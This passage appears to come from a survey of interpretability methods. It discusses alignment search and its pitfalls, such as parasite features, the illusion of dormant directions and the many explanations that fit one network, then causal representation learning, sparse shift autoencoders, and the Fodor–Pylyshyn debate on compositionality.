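The second task was indirect object identification, in which a language model must complete a sentence such as "Ann and Bob found a mango, and Bob gave it to" with "Ann". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest sizes learn the task, but when the maps were non-linear, the algorithm fitted randomly initialised models of every size with 100% accuracy. These random models violate the fifth assumption because they cannot do the task.

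Training did reduce how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to master the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map fitted this model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance. This is some reason to trust linear maps, since we would expect a good test to fail on a model that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally.

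The non-linear representation dilemma is that an investigator who allows any map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can confirm any algorithm, while one who allows only linear maps will miss whatever the network stores non-linearly. Researchers had the same argument about probes a few years earlier, and never settled whether a powerful probe was finding information in a network or learning the task itself.

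### Parasite features

A linear alignment map cannot act as a lookup table, but it can still produce a false explanation. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes one type of false explanation that requires only two directions in a layer's activations. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other changes the output when an experimenter moves the activation along it. The network may use the two directions for unrelated purposes, but an alignment map can combine them into a single feature that seems to carry information about the property to the output.

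They illustrate this with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They imagine adding one neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose that a neuron n controls the verb, with negative values for "is" and positive values for "are", and that the added gender neuron g is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman". The base is "the man next to the counter", with (n, g) = (−1, −3), and the source is "the woman next to the counter", with (n, g) = (−1, 3). The value of n is the same in both because both subjects are singular.

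| Part copied from the source | New (n, g) | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Number neuron n | (−1, −3) | is |
| Gender neuron g | (−1, 3) | is |
| Both neurons | (−1, 3) | is |
| Component along the direction (1, 1) | (2, 0) | are |

Swapping from woman into man along the diagonal direction, at 45 degrees to both neurons, splits the gender difference of 6 equally between them. This moves n from −1 to 2 and changes the verb from singular to plural. The opposite swap, from man into woman, moves n to −4 and leaves the verb singular. An experimenter who proposed that men take singular verbs and women plural ones would find that every swap between the genders matched the prediction, even though gender never affects verb number in this model.

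If g were only −1 or +1, the same swap would move n to 0, which is not enough to flip the verb. Rotations have this limit because they read and write along the same direction. For a general linear map, swapping one coordinate gives

h′ = h_b + ⟨r, h_s − h_b⟩ w

where h_b and h_s are the activations for the base and the source, r is the direction that the map reads and w is the direction that it writes. The angle brackets measure how far apart the two activations are along r. With r = (0, 1) and w = (2, 1), the map reads only gender and writes mostly number, and n moves from −1 to 3. Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that a linear map of this kind exists whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart along the first direction, compared with the spread within each group and the distance to the point where the output flips. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

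The experiments used a map that rotates the activation and then stretches two of its dimensions, so it is only slightly more flexible than a rotation. When trained on the false gender rule in Pythia 1B, it controlled the verb more strongly than plain rotations did. In Qwen2 1.5B, the best swap with this map made the intended verb about 17 times more likely relative to the other verb, compared with about 8 times for a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, both kinds of map reached roughly 12 times, so plain rotations may already find parasite features in some models.

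It is implausible that gender controls number, but the second experiment tested a plausible variable, the 1 that people carry in two-digit addition. DAS had largely failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B. The more flexible map seemed to find it, because swapping in a different carry value changed the answers to new sums by 10, as predicted.

Three checks suggest that the map had not found a real carry variable. First, the same method could make the carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy, which no sensible addition algorithm does. Second, removing the two dimensions from the activations lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This drop was slightly larger than the drop from removing two random dimensions, but far smaller than one would expect from losing the carry, although other parts of the model could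 have compensated. Third, the researchers moved activations to points throughout the two-dimensional space and recorded the outputs. Sums with and without a carry both lay in a middle region where the answer did not change. The regions where it rose or fell by 10 lay to either side, in a direction perpendicular to the one separating the two groups. When the researchers repeated this test for real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences each lay inside the region for their own verb.

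Llama may still store a carry variable non-linearly. The experiment shows only that this map's high score is not evidence for one.

### The interpretability illusion

Parasite features extend an earlier finding. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described an "interpretability illusion" that combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one. The disconnected direction differs between two prompts, but nothing later in the network reads it. The dormant direction could change the output but has the same value for both prompts. An experimenter who swaps along the diagonal between them,

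v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2,

moves the activation by half the disconnected difference along each direction. The network ignores the movement along the first and responds to the movement along the second.

Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common in the feed-forward layers of language models. These layers compute a wide vector and then compress it, so many directions in the wide vector don't affect anything later. In GPT-2 small, they used DAS to find a direction in one such layer that seemed to encode the position of a name in the indirect object task, although earlier work had found that the layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They also linked the illusion to fact editing, in which researchers change a stored fact by adjusting one layer's weights. Such edits had worked even in layers that did not seem to hold the fact, and it would explain this if the edits activated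 a dormant pathway.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who had helped develop DAS, replied in 2024. According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues, Wu's group argued that a genuine feature may also lie partly along directions that later layers ignore. Suppose a network stores a variable equally in two neurons, and the next layer reads only the first. The right direction for the variable is then the diagonal between the two neurons' axes, even though the second neuron has no effect.

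This is a good objection to calling every such direction an illusion, but an experimenter can distinguish the two cases by copying both neurons. If the network stores the variable in both, copying them changes the output just as the diagonal swap does. In the example with the man and the woman, it changes nothing.

One can still describe that example as two real pathways that cancel, with the component along (1, 1) raising n by 3 and the component along (1, −1) lowering it by 3. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically possible. They find it implausible because the same argument would put a cancelling pair in nearly every feed-forward layer between two parts of a network that communicate about a feature, and it is hard to see why training would produce so many mechanisms that do nothing.

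DAS also has a more general bias towards parts of an activation that have a larger effect than the whole. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction. The bias arises because DAS usually trains its direction to make the target output more likely, with no upper limit. In one case, swapping a single learned direction just before the output of a small language model changed the model's judgement of a movie review three times as much as replacing the entire review did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input.

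The usual accuracy score can hide this problem because it measures only whether the output flipped. A swap that pushes the output three times too far scores the same as one that pushes it the right distance. DAS even found effects at places in the networks where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

### Many explanations for one network

Even if every successful swap reflected something real, more than one explanation might pass the test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in many ways. For example, one can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or check separately for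 "first but not second" and "second but not first".

They first started from the network and looked for circuits, meaning subsets of neurons and connections that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. They found 85 circuits, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps, or more than 45,000 in total. They then started from two algorithms for computing XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps under every swap. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

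Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced these numbers, presumably because it left fewer neurons idle, but they stayed above one.

These counts overstate the problem in one respect. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different groups of neurons as two incompatible explanations, though many people would accept either. But the two algorithms for XOR differ in the steps they attribute to the network, and perfect scores for both gave no way to choose between them. It is also unclear whether a large model trained on varied data would allow so many explanations, because such a model can't be searched exhaustively.

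Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues defended DAS partly on the practical ground that its explanations let people predict and control a network. Several incompatible explanations can all do that, much as Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results. The practical defence is weaker for untried inputs, on which the explanations may disagree.

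### What each remedy buys

The simplest remedy is to restrict the alignment map. Allowing only rotations removes the lookup tables and makes parasite features harder to find, but it can miss real variables. Neuroscientists face the same choice when they map brain activity to computer models. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that some consider linear maps too permissive and others too restrictive. A failed linear search also does not prove that a variable is stored non-linearly. Researchers first thought that the Othello model represented the board non-linearly, but linear probes succeeded after Nanda and colleagues relabelled the stones.

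Testing on new inputs protects against maps that have memorised their training examples. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing in the indirect object task, their non-linear maps scored poorly. But this does not detect parasite features. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a map to make Llama judge a review as positive or negative according to whether it was about food or entertainment. On reviews with entirely new nouns and adjectives, a swap still made the target judgement about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The map had learned a general relation between two directions, so it worked on new words even though the model does not normally use that relation.

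Another check is whether a swap leaves the network in a state it could reach on its own. In the example with the man and the woman, the swap sets the gender neuron to 0, which no sentence about a man or a woman does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* distinguishes harmless departures, which affect only directions the network ignores, from those that activate hidden pathways. The check works best against dormant directions, which become active only because of the swap. A parasite feature may pass the check, because the direction that changes the verb is one the model routinely uses for plural subjects, so the swap may produce a state that is normal for other sentences.

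Running the same search on a network with random weights measures how much the map can achieve by itself. If the random network scores 100%, the same score on a trained network is worthless as evidence. But this comparison would probably miss many parasite features, because a random network has no learned direction that controls verbs for the map to exploit. A better control for those features is to test a false algorithm on the trained network, such as a rule that women take plural verbs or a carry that adds 7. If the method confirms the false algorithm as readily as the proposed one, its success with the proposed one is weak evidence.

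These controls help to decide whether a map has found anything real. A separate question is when two descriptions of a representation amount to the same explanation. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, consider representations in which each concept occupies a block of several coordinates. Some methods guarantee block identifiability, meaning they recover each block as a whole but leave its internal coordinates undetermined. Zaghw and colleagues proved that this remaining freedom is harmless, because every causal abstraction built on the blocks survives any invertible re-description within each block and any reordering of the coordinates, as long as one keeps track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other re-description breaks at least one such abstraction.

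A re-description can cause problems when it mixes two blocks. For example, two binary variables, x₁ and x₂, can be re-described as y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 then means copying the current value of y₂ into y₁, rather than setting a coordinate to a fixed value. Recovering x₁ also requires both new coordinates. The earlier re-description of x, y and z as (x + y, y, z) mixes variables in the same way.

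To try this out, Zaghw and colleagues trained several small networks to compress and reconstruct artificial data with two known blocks. They changed a concept in one network and transferred the change to four others, all of which gave results close to the correct ones. Six other intended recipients had reconstructed the data too poorly to be included. The theorem also assumes that the blocks and a correct abstraction are already known. It can therefore shorten a list of explanations by grouping those that differ only harmlessly, but it cannot show whether any of them is true.

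In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks share an interpretation, which they call interpretive equivalence, without choosing an algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering parts that do not matter for the task. They then compare each network's activations with those of its own variant and those of the other network, measuring how well a linear function can convert one set of activations into the other. If the two networks work in the same way, each should be as close to the other network as to its own variant. The score is 1 when a network is equally likely to be closer to either one, and 0 when it is always closer to its own variant.

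They calibrated the method on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how similar two algorithms are. On the indirect object task, the score averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, and 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

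The method uses no alignment map to a proposed algorithm, so a parasite feature has nothing to exploit. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a large one. But models from one family have similar designs and training data, which could make their activations similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. The method also requires knowing which parts of a network do not matter for the task. For real language models, Sun and Toneva took this from earlier circuit studies, so a mistake in those circuits would carry over into the score.

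## Can the causes behind the data be recovered from a representation?

The interventions described so far reveal causes inside a network. Under some conditions, a representation can also reveal causes in the world, such as the animal, the light and the camera position behind a photograph. This usually requires seeing how the data change when the causes change.

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, set out the problem. Most research on causality starts with variables that somebody has already chosen, such as exercise and heart failure. A camera supplies only pixels. Causal representation learning tries to discover the variables, and the causal links among them, from such raw data. It assumes that a few hidden causes c₁ to cₙ produce the data x:

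cᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of cᵢ, uᵢ)

x = g(c₁, …, cₙ)

Each uᵢ is a random influence independent of the others. The rules fᵢ and the function g are unknown. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) also requires that two different sets of causes never produce the same data through g, because no method could tell apart sets that did.

Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a finger that moves and makes an object fall. Many pixels change, but in a causal description only the positions of the finger and the object change.

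Much earlier work looked for factors that vary independently. This goal is too narrow because distinct things can occur together. Forks and knives, for example, tend to appear together, but a good representation should still treat them as separate things.

### Why observation alone is not enough

Suppose there are two hidden causes, c₁ and c₂, which are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees to get two rival causes:

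u₁ = (c₁ + c₂)/√2

u₂ = (c₂ − c₁)/√2

Each rival also has a normal distribution with variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly normal. So u₁ and u₂ have the same distribution as c₁ and c₂. If g produces the data from the true causes, then a function that undoes the rotation and then applies g produces the same data from the rivals. If c₁ is an object's brightness and c₂ its size, u₁ is a meaningless blend of the two, yet we could not rule it out with any number of photographs.

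If g is linear, this problem arises only when the causes are normally distributed, because rotating other distributions usually makes the causes dependent. But if g can be any smooth function, the problem arises whatever the distribution. We can stretch each independent cause until it is normally distributed, rotate the pair, and then reverse the stretching to get a new pair of independent causes with the original distributions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in their position paper on causality and interpretability, cite Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) and Locatello and colleagues (2019) for proofs that nobody can recover hidden causes from unlabelled observations without further assumptions.

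The same problem affects an autoencoder, a network that encodes an activation in new coordinates and decodes it again. Adding any invertible mixing step after the encoder and its inverse before the decoder leaves the reconstruction just as good. If one solution has separate coordinates for speech and music, an equally good one may have coordinates that blend the two.

### How a second environment helps

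Suppose we also have data from a second environment, in which the variance of c₁ is 4 and nothing else has changed. The covariance of the rotated causes is now

(variance of c₂ − variance of c₁)/2 = (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5

Each has variance 2.5, so their correlation is −0.6. The true causes are still uncorrelated, which rules out the 45-degree rotation.

The second environment also rules out every other linear mixture. Any two candidates can be written as v₁ = pc₁ + qc₂ and v₂ = rc₁ + sc₂. Their covariance is pr + qs in the first environment and 4pr + qs in the second. Both are zero only if pr = 0 and qs = 0, so neither cause can appear in both candidates. One candidate must be a multiple of c₁ and the other a multiple of c₂. The data therefore identify the causes up to order, sign and scale.

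This argument requires the causes to be uncorrelated in both environments, g to stay the same, and the candidates to be linear mixtures of the true causes. The change also has to affect the two causes differently. If both variances had risen to 4, the rotated causes would have remained uncorrelated, and the new data could not have ruled them out.

### Recovering every cause, or only some

With enough interventions it is possible to recover the causal links too. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, proved this for data that come in pairs, one observation from before an intervention and one from after it. Nobody has to say which cause the intervention changed. The theorem assumes that:

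1. The function g is smooth and invertible.
2. Each cause is a continuous quantity, and the rule for it is a smooth, invertible function of its random influence uᵢ when its direct causes are fixed.
3. An intervention replaces the rule for one cause at a time, which cuts that cause off from its own causes.
4. Every cause is the target of some interventions.
5. The other random influences are the same before and after.

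Any two models that fit such data then have the same causal links and the same causes, up to order and a smooth re-scaling of each cause. The links are recoverable because, if c₁ causes c₂, intervening on c₁ usually changes both, while intervening on c₂ leaves c₁ unchanged. In Brehmer and colleagues' tests on simple images, including pictures of a simulated robot, a method based on the theorem reliably found the causes and their links.

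Each pair shows what would have happened in the same situation had one thing been different. This is counterfactual evidence, the top rung of the causal ladder, and it is rare outside simulations. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) therefore try to recover only a few chosen concepts, and they use filtered data instead of interventions.

In their theory, a concept is a direction a in the space of hidden variables z, and the product ⟨a, z⟩ measures how strongly an example has the concept. One starts with a general dataset, such as images of many objects, and filters it in various ways, for instance by keeping only dark red objects. The theorem recovers the strength of each concept, up to order, scale and a constant shift, under these assumptions:

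1. The function from hidden variables to data is differentiable and never gives the same data twice.
2. The concept directions are linearly independent.
3. The filtering is imprecise, with normally distributed errors.
4. The filtered datasets vary enough in which concepts they select and at what strengths. In particular, for any two concepts, some dataset selects on the first but not the second.

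Recovering n concepts typically takes n + 2 datasets. If the data have 1,000 hidden variables and we want five concepts, seven datasets are enough, whereas earlier theorems would require about 1,000. We don't need to know which concepts each dataset was filtered for. But filtering is a form of observation, so the theorem does not let us recover causal links among the concepts.

Rajendran and colleagues tested the theorem only on small synthetic problems, with two to four concepts and three to eight hidden variables. The average correlation between recovered and true values ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. In their experiment on LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, they assumed that the model already represented truthfulness linearly. They used the theory to design a method for pushing activations towards truthful answers, which raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 25.7% to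 29.5%. An existing method reached 28.8% and disturbed the model's other predictions less. This small gain is weak evidence about whether the theorem's assumptions hold for language models.

Researchers can also learn a simplified causal model from data, instead of proposing one and testing it as users of distributed alignment search do. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) shows that when a few underlying quantities carry the influences among many measured variables, those quantities form a causal abstraction of the detailed system. It also gives conditions under which the quantities can be identified from the data.

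### Recovering concepts from language models

Researchers apply these ideas to language models by treating the concepts behind a text as its hidden causes and trying to recover them from the model's activations. Success would show that the activations carry separate information about each concept but, as with a probe, would not show that the model uses that information.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) aren't guaranteed to recover the causes behind the data, because many different dictionaries can be equally sparse and equally accurate. They still make assumptions about how examples with a concept differ from those without it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) notes that one common design assumes a flat boundary can separate the two groups, while another assumes the angles of their activations can.

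*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) gets a guarantee by using pairs of texts. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) encodes the difference between two texts' activations instead of the activations themselves. One example pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame". Three concepts change and two stay the same, and the SSAE doesn't need labels showing which ones changed.

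Suppose the activation is a linear function of the concepts, a = Ac, where A is a matrix with one column per concept. The difference between two activations is then A times the difference in concepts, so every unchanged concept drops out. This matters because a text may involve far more concepts than an activation has dimensions, in which case no method could recover all of them by inverting A. The theorem makes four assumptions:

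1. The model encodes concepts linearly.
2. The concepts that vary have linearly independent directions, so there can be no more of them than dimensions.
3. The changes are varied enough. They must cover every direction in the space of varying concepts, and for each concept, the pairs that leave it fixed must between them change all the others.
4. The sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The third assumption can hold even when no pair isolates a single concept. For example, it holds if every pair changes exactly two of colour, shape and texture, and all three combinations occur. It fails if colour and shape always change together.

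Under these assumptions, the best-fitting SSAE recovers the varying concepts up to order and scale, provided that its average number of active coordinates is at most the true average number of changed concepts. This works because mixing concepts makes the typical change less sparse. In the rotation example, a change of (2, 0) in the true causes has one non-zero entry, but in the rotated coordinates it becomes (1.41, −1.41), which has two. A change of exactly (1, 1) is an exception because it has only one non-zero entry in the rotated coordinates, but the fourth assumption gives such changes zero probability.

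In practice, nobody knows the true number of changed concepts, and training limits the total size of the entries rather than how many are nonzero. Experiments must therefore test whether the guarantee still holds. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested SSAEs on final-layer activations from the language models Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. They matched the learned coordinates with known concepts and averaged the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. The table compares the Gemma results with those of a linear probe, which learns from the concept labels.

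| Data | SSAE | Best ordinary SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists: language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Word lists: correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The SSAE does much better than ordinary SAEs on a controlled word list with correlated concepts, which the ordinary SAEs blended together. On more natural text its lead is small, and for refusal the lead is within the variation between training runs. The theorem's assumptions may hold only loosely for such text. The theorem also assumes that the number of varying concepts is known, but the researchers gave the SSAE as many coordinates as the activation has dimensions. When they varied the number of coordinates, extra ones substantially lowered the recovery score but made the model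 easier to steer.

The clearest practical benefit of SSAEs was in transfer to new words. An SSAE direction learned from changing words for occupations from English to French also worked on words for household objects, while directions from ordinary SAEs did no better on those words than simple baselines. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues do not claim that SSAEs are better in general.

### Deriving linearity from training

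An SSAE assumes that the model encodes concepts linearly. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, instead try to derive a form of linearity from how language models learn. They treat each concept as a hidden variable with a limited number of values, such as past, present and future for tense. These variables may depend on each other in any way, and together they generate both the text so far, x, and the next token. For a model that has learned to predict the next token optimally, Liu and colleagues proved that the final representation is approximately

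f(x) ≈ A · [log p(z₁ | x), …, log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b

Here p(z₁ | x) is the probability of each value of the first concept given the text, A is a fixed matrix, and b is a fixed vector. The representation therefore encodes the log probability of each value linearly.

The theorem has three conditions. First, the output vectors of the possible next tokens must differ in enough directions, which is nearly always true. Second, the text must almost completely determine the concepts, which is doubtful for short or ambiguous texts. An opening such as "The bank" leaves it unclear whether the topic is money or rivers. Third, the probabilities of the concepts must not change much from one next token to another.

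Even if all three conditions hold, the theorem is not enough to undo the mixing, because many choices of A and the probabilities would give the same representation. Liu and colleagues also assume that only a few concept values are probable for any one text. They impose sparsity on the probabilities rather than their logarithms, because a log-probability of zero means that a value is certain. They rely on older theorems about sparse dictionaries for the claim that sparsity makes the answer unique. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues point out that those theorems require dictionary directions to be nearly uncorrelated, which may not hold in language models for related concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness.

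The experiments used real activations from three Pythia models, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 1.7B. The true probabilities are unknown, so the researchers estimated them with linear classifiers, using pairs of texts that differ in one of 27 concepts. The best version of their method correlated with these estimates at about 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for SAEs. This is a real improvement, but the justification for using the classifiers as a standard comes from the same theorem as the method, so the result is better evidence that the two agree than that either is correct. When the researchers trained classifiers on the extracted features for 113 other tasks with few examples, their method often outperformed SAEs, but not by a statistically significant margin. It also did better than SAEs on nearly all of eight tests with altered or unfamiliar text.

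### Preferring the simplest causal model

Another way to choose between models that fit the data equally well is to prefer the simplest, meaning the one with the fewest causal links. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle, called causal minimality, to image generators. It assumes a hierarchy in which parts combine to produce wholes. For example, wheels, a frame and handlebars make a bicycle only in the right arrangement, so the concept "bicycle" is an effect of its parts and their arrangement.

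The theorem recovers the concepts at every level, up to order and an invertible re-scaling of each one. It assumes that the image preserves all information about the concepts, that the probabilities vary smoothly, and that parts respond differently enough to changes in the whole. It also requires each part to have a distinctive pattern of links. For example, if "wheel" contributes to both "bicycle" and "car", and nothing else contributes to both, the wheel can be identified as what they share. The learned model must also have no more links into any concept than the true model has. However, if knights and horses always appear together in the data, the method will learn them as a single concept.

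Kong and colleagues studied real activations from two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Flux.1-Schnell, but not from language models. Both generators start with noise and remove it in steps to produce an image. The researchers trained SAEs at an early, a middle and a late step, then used a standard algorithm to look for causal links between features at different steps. In one example, an early feature covered a cat's whole face, and late features covered its eyes and mouth. Removing the strongest early feature changed images far more than removing the strongest late one.

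The results fit the theory, but they would also fit simpler explanations. Earlier studies had found that these generators settle the overall layout before the details. There is also no known true hierarchy to compare with the learned one. Suppressing the features for nudity cut the rate of nudity on one set of prompts from 17.8% to 0.25%, with little loss in the quality of other images. This is evidence that the features affect the generator's output, but weaker evidence that they are the causes of real photographs.

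### Do ordinary networks reproduce causal relations?

Most networks are trained without any of these constraints, but they might still learn causal relations from their data. Wang and Boddeti tested this on images in *Do learned representations respect causal relationships?* (2022). They trained a separate network to predict each attribute, such as whether a person is smiling, and checked whether the representations of two attributes had the same causal relation as the attributes themselves.

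The researchers could not intervene on the attributes, so they trained another network to infer the direction of causation from observational data. It used clues such as the fact that an effect is often easier to predict from its cause than the cause is from the effect. The network classified each pair of variables as the first causing the second, the second causing the first, or neither. On synthetic data with types of relation it had not seen, it was right 75% of the time on average.

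In the main experiment, Wang and Boddeti selected images so that the labels followed a known relation, such as the colour of the floor influencing the colour of the wall in simple computer-generated scenes. In most cases the representations showed the same relation as the labels. The match improved as the networks learned to predict the attributes and weakened when they overfitted. It was also weaker for faces than for the simple scenes, according to their slides.

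The result was much weaker on an unmodified face dataset. A separate method suggested that smiling has a slight effect on how visible the eyes are. Only about 20% of the samples of representations agreed, and the rest showed no relation. Nobody knows the true relation, and both methods are unreliable when relations are weak.

Even the positive result can be explained without assuming that the networks learned anything about causes beyond the statistical pattern linking the labels. A representation that predicts a label accurately will vary much as the label does, so that pattern will also appear between the representations of two labels.

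Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, looked for relations among concepts in a language model. They assume that each activation is a linear mixture of concepts, and that each concept depends linearly on others at the same token and at earlier ones:

zₜ = B₁zₜ₋₁ + B₂zₜ₋₂ + … + Mzₜ + εₜ

The vector zₜ contains the concepts at token t. The matrices B₁, B₂ and so on contain the delayed effects, M contains the effects within a token, and εₜ is independent noise. The noise must not be normally distributed, or the rotation problem would return, so the model uses a more sharply peaked distribution.

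Their theorem shows that the concepts can be recovered up to order and scale if the probabilities are smooth and never zero, the past influences the concepts in sufficiently varied ways, and the links are sparse. If concepts linked within a token also have different causes at earlier tokens, the causal links can be recovered too.

On synthetic data with up to 1,024 dimensions, the recovered concepts had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. Earlier methods with similar guarantees ran out of memory at a few hundred dimensions or fewer. On activations from Pythia 160M, the method found that a feature for "appeals" in legal texts predicts a later feature for "affirmed", as one would expect from reports of court decisions. It also linked nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them.

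Song and colleagues measured how clearly such links stood out by dividing the strength of the expected link by the standard deviation of all the links. For legal text, the ratio was 19.95, compared with 0.54 for an ordinary SAE followed by regression. The measure favours their method because its training pushes most links towards zero, which shrinks the standard deviation. The theorem also does not cover the main Pythia examples, which used 3,072 features for activations with 768 dimensions, because it requires an invertible mixture.

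It is also unclear in what sense these links are causal. A layer's activation at one token does not directly produce the same layer's activation at the next, because information from earlier tokens arrives through lower layers. The word "appeals" also does not cause a court to affirm a decision. The links are best read as regularities in legal writing that the activations reflect, at least until someone changes one feature and checks whether the other changes too.

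### Are there true concepts to recover?

All these theorems assume that the data have true hidden causes. This assumption is reasonable for a simulated robot, whose designer knows what moves, but less clearly so for language. There may be no fact about which concepts lie behind a sentence, and a language model may organise text in ways that match no human concept. If so, a guarantee that a method recovers the true concepts would not apply.

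Joshi, Mueller and colleagues accept that interpretability has no list of true concepts, but reply that identifiability does not need one, because it describes what the available evidence can distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, we cannot recover sentiment and topic separately until we have texts in which one changes without the other. A recovered factor may be something people have no word for yet.

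This reply seems right, but it weakens the claim of recovery. Two researchers who collect different pairs of texts may recover different concepts from the same network, and both may be correct about the variation they observed. The choice of data then partly determines which concepts are recovered, as labels do in other methods.

How precisely a concept must be recovered also depends on the purpose. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest that any invertible linear mixture of the concepts is enough for a yes-or-no classifier, because a flat boundary between two groups stays flat after the mixing. Steering a model may only require finding the subspace that holds a group of related concepts. Editing one piece of a model's knowledge without disturbing the rest requires separating the individual concepts, and this task depends most on the assumptions about the data.

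## What makes a representation compositional?

Recovering separate concepts from an activation does not show how a network combines them. Long before deep learning, philosophers and psychologists argued about whether networks can combine parts properly.

### The argument that networks lack constituents

In the 1980s most cognitive scientists held the "classical" view that the mind manipulates symbols, much as a computer program does. Connectionists proposed to model the mind with neural networks instead. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, objected that such networks could not explain some basic features of thought.

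One of these features is productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of sentences with limited means. Connectionists could reply that nobody understands more than a limited number. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore rely more on systematicity, the fact that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. No English speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book might have that gap, because one can learn any page of it without the rest.

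Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by constituents, meaning that the mental representations of "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" have the same parts in different arrangements. In a classical machine, the symbol "A and B" contains the symbol "A" as a part, and one rule extracts the first part of any expression with that form. In the networks they considered, one node stands for "A and B", another stands for "A", and a connection lets the first excite the second. Only the label of the "A and B" node has parts, and the network would run the same way if someone changed all the labels.

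A representation has to record which property or role belongs to which object, a requirement known as the binding problem. Giving each part of a sentence its own node does not solve it. If "John loves Mary" activates the nodes "John as subject", "loves" and "Mary as object", then "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same nodes as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Adding nodes such as "John as lover of Mary" would separate the two, but the network would need roughly as many nodes as there are sentences.

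Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could have constituents by implementing a classical symbol machine. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they fail as a theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing a language of symbols, they are no alternative to the classical theory. The argument does not rule out a network that happens to behave systematically. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* that Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was that learning by association cannot guarantee such behaviour.

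### Binding by multiplication

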